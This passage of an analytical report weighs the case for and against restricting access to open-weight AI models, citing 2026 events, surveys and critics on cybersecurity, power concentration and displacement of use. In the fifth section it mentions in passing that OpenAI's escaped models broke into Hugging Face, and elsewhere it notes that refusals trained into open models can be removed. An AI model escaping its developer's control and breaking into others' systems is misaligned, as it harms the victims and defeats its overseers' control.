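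The lag also depends on developers continuing to publish their models' weights. Meta has moved from open models to a closed one, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest model. @IT reports that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has grown, increasingly for commercial reasons. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, restrictions on closed models could remain effective for much longer.

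### The case for restriction

Restriction gives defenders time. AISI calls the lag before others get similar abilities without the safeguards a window in which people with the best closed models can prepare. Defenders seem to be using this time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosed software flaws after the release of Claude Mythos. A Mozilla engineer told Anthropic that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox.

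However, a lag of half a year is short. In October 2026, Epoch found that an open model, GLM-5.3, could write working attacks on Firefox flaws for which Mozilla had written fixes that had not yet reached users. Finding a flaw first helps only if the fix is in place before the attack. In biology, the American DNA screening policy alone will take longer to come fully into force than any lag in the table.

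A developer also cannot take back a dangerous model after publishing it, whereas a government can later lift a restriction on a model that proves harmless. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models, and users can often remove the refusals that developers train into these models. This argument for restriction is strongest for models with abilities that no published model has, because withholding a model that only matches an existing open one protects very little.

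### The case against restriction

Restrictions also inconvenience some defenders. When OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face turned to closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some security researchers say the limits on OpenAI's programme for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed.

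Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right. Hugging Face has unusually skilled staff, so its success is not evidence that an ordinary hospital could do the same. Hugging Face's experience shows that vetting has to happen before an emergency, since even a two-day review is too slow during an attack.

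Restriction also concentrates power. A few companies decide who may use the most capable models, and in June 2026 a government chose the first customers for one of them. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI compares leaving these decisions to companies with letting companies set pollution limits for drinking water, according to the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, which relayed an article in TIME. Government control also has dangers. OpenAI said that the June approval process should not become the long-term default, and foreign users had no say in a directive that excluded them.

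Restricting access to a model's weights also limits outside safety researchers, because some of the research, including work by AISI's own staff, requires the weights, and a vetted user of an online model gets only its answers. A developer could let selected researchers study the weights on its premises, but it would then be choosing who examines its model. Researchers can still use older open models for much of this work, though these may not behave like the newest closed ones.

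After Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, the White House suggested that it might bar American firms from using Chinese models. Within days, 235 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter against restricting open models. Many signatories sell hardware or services that benefit from free models, so they have commercial as well as principled reasons to oppose restrictions.

### Whether restriction drives use out of sight

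In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026), Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argued that limiting open models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. The argument starts from the unequal distribution of hardware. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. Most other countries cannot train a leading model, but they can download a smaller one and adapt it.

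He reasons that if governments block that route, users will turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western rules, where authorities can see less of what they do. He also points out that if providers let customers retrain closed models, that training can remove the safeguards. He would allow wide distribution of weights and build the checks into chips, with an international body to oversee them.

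His evidence for displacement is suggestive. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organization had banned. But those employees mostly wanted a convenient tool for work, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what governments would lose by restricting a model with dangerous abilities. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* argues that unpredictable American decisions about access are pushing users towards Chinese open models. On the marketplace OpenRouter, use of leading Chinese models tripled in June 2026, while use of American ones rose by two-thirds. Chinese models are also much cheaper, so the restrictions explain only part of that growth.

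The point about retraining is weaker. A provider can inspect the data a customer uses to retrain a closed model, refuse the job or close the account, but nobody has these controls over a person who has downloaded a model's weights.

Gomes objects to restrictions that offer users no supervised alternative. He accepts that monitored cloud services with subsidized access would keep more activity auditable. The vetted programmes of 2026 partly fit that description, and OpenAI has promised $1 billion to subsidize access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. These programmes do little for a university in a country that American rules exclude.

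Gomes's own remedy, monitoring through chip hardware, is not ready. Barnett and colleagues place it among the measures that lack even working prototypes, and chips already sold would not have it. If a developer published a dangerous model now, expecting chips to enforce the rules later, it could not recall the copies if those chips never came. Gomes has the stronger case for models that add little to what anyone can already download, because restricting them would burden lawful users considerably and barely hinder attackers.
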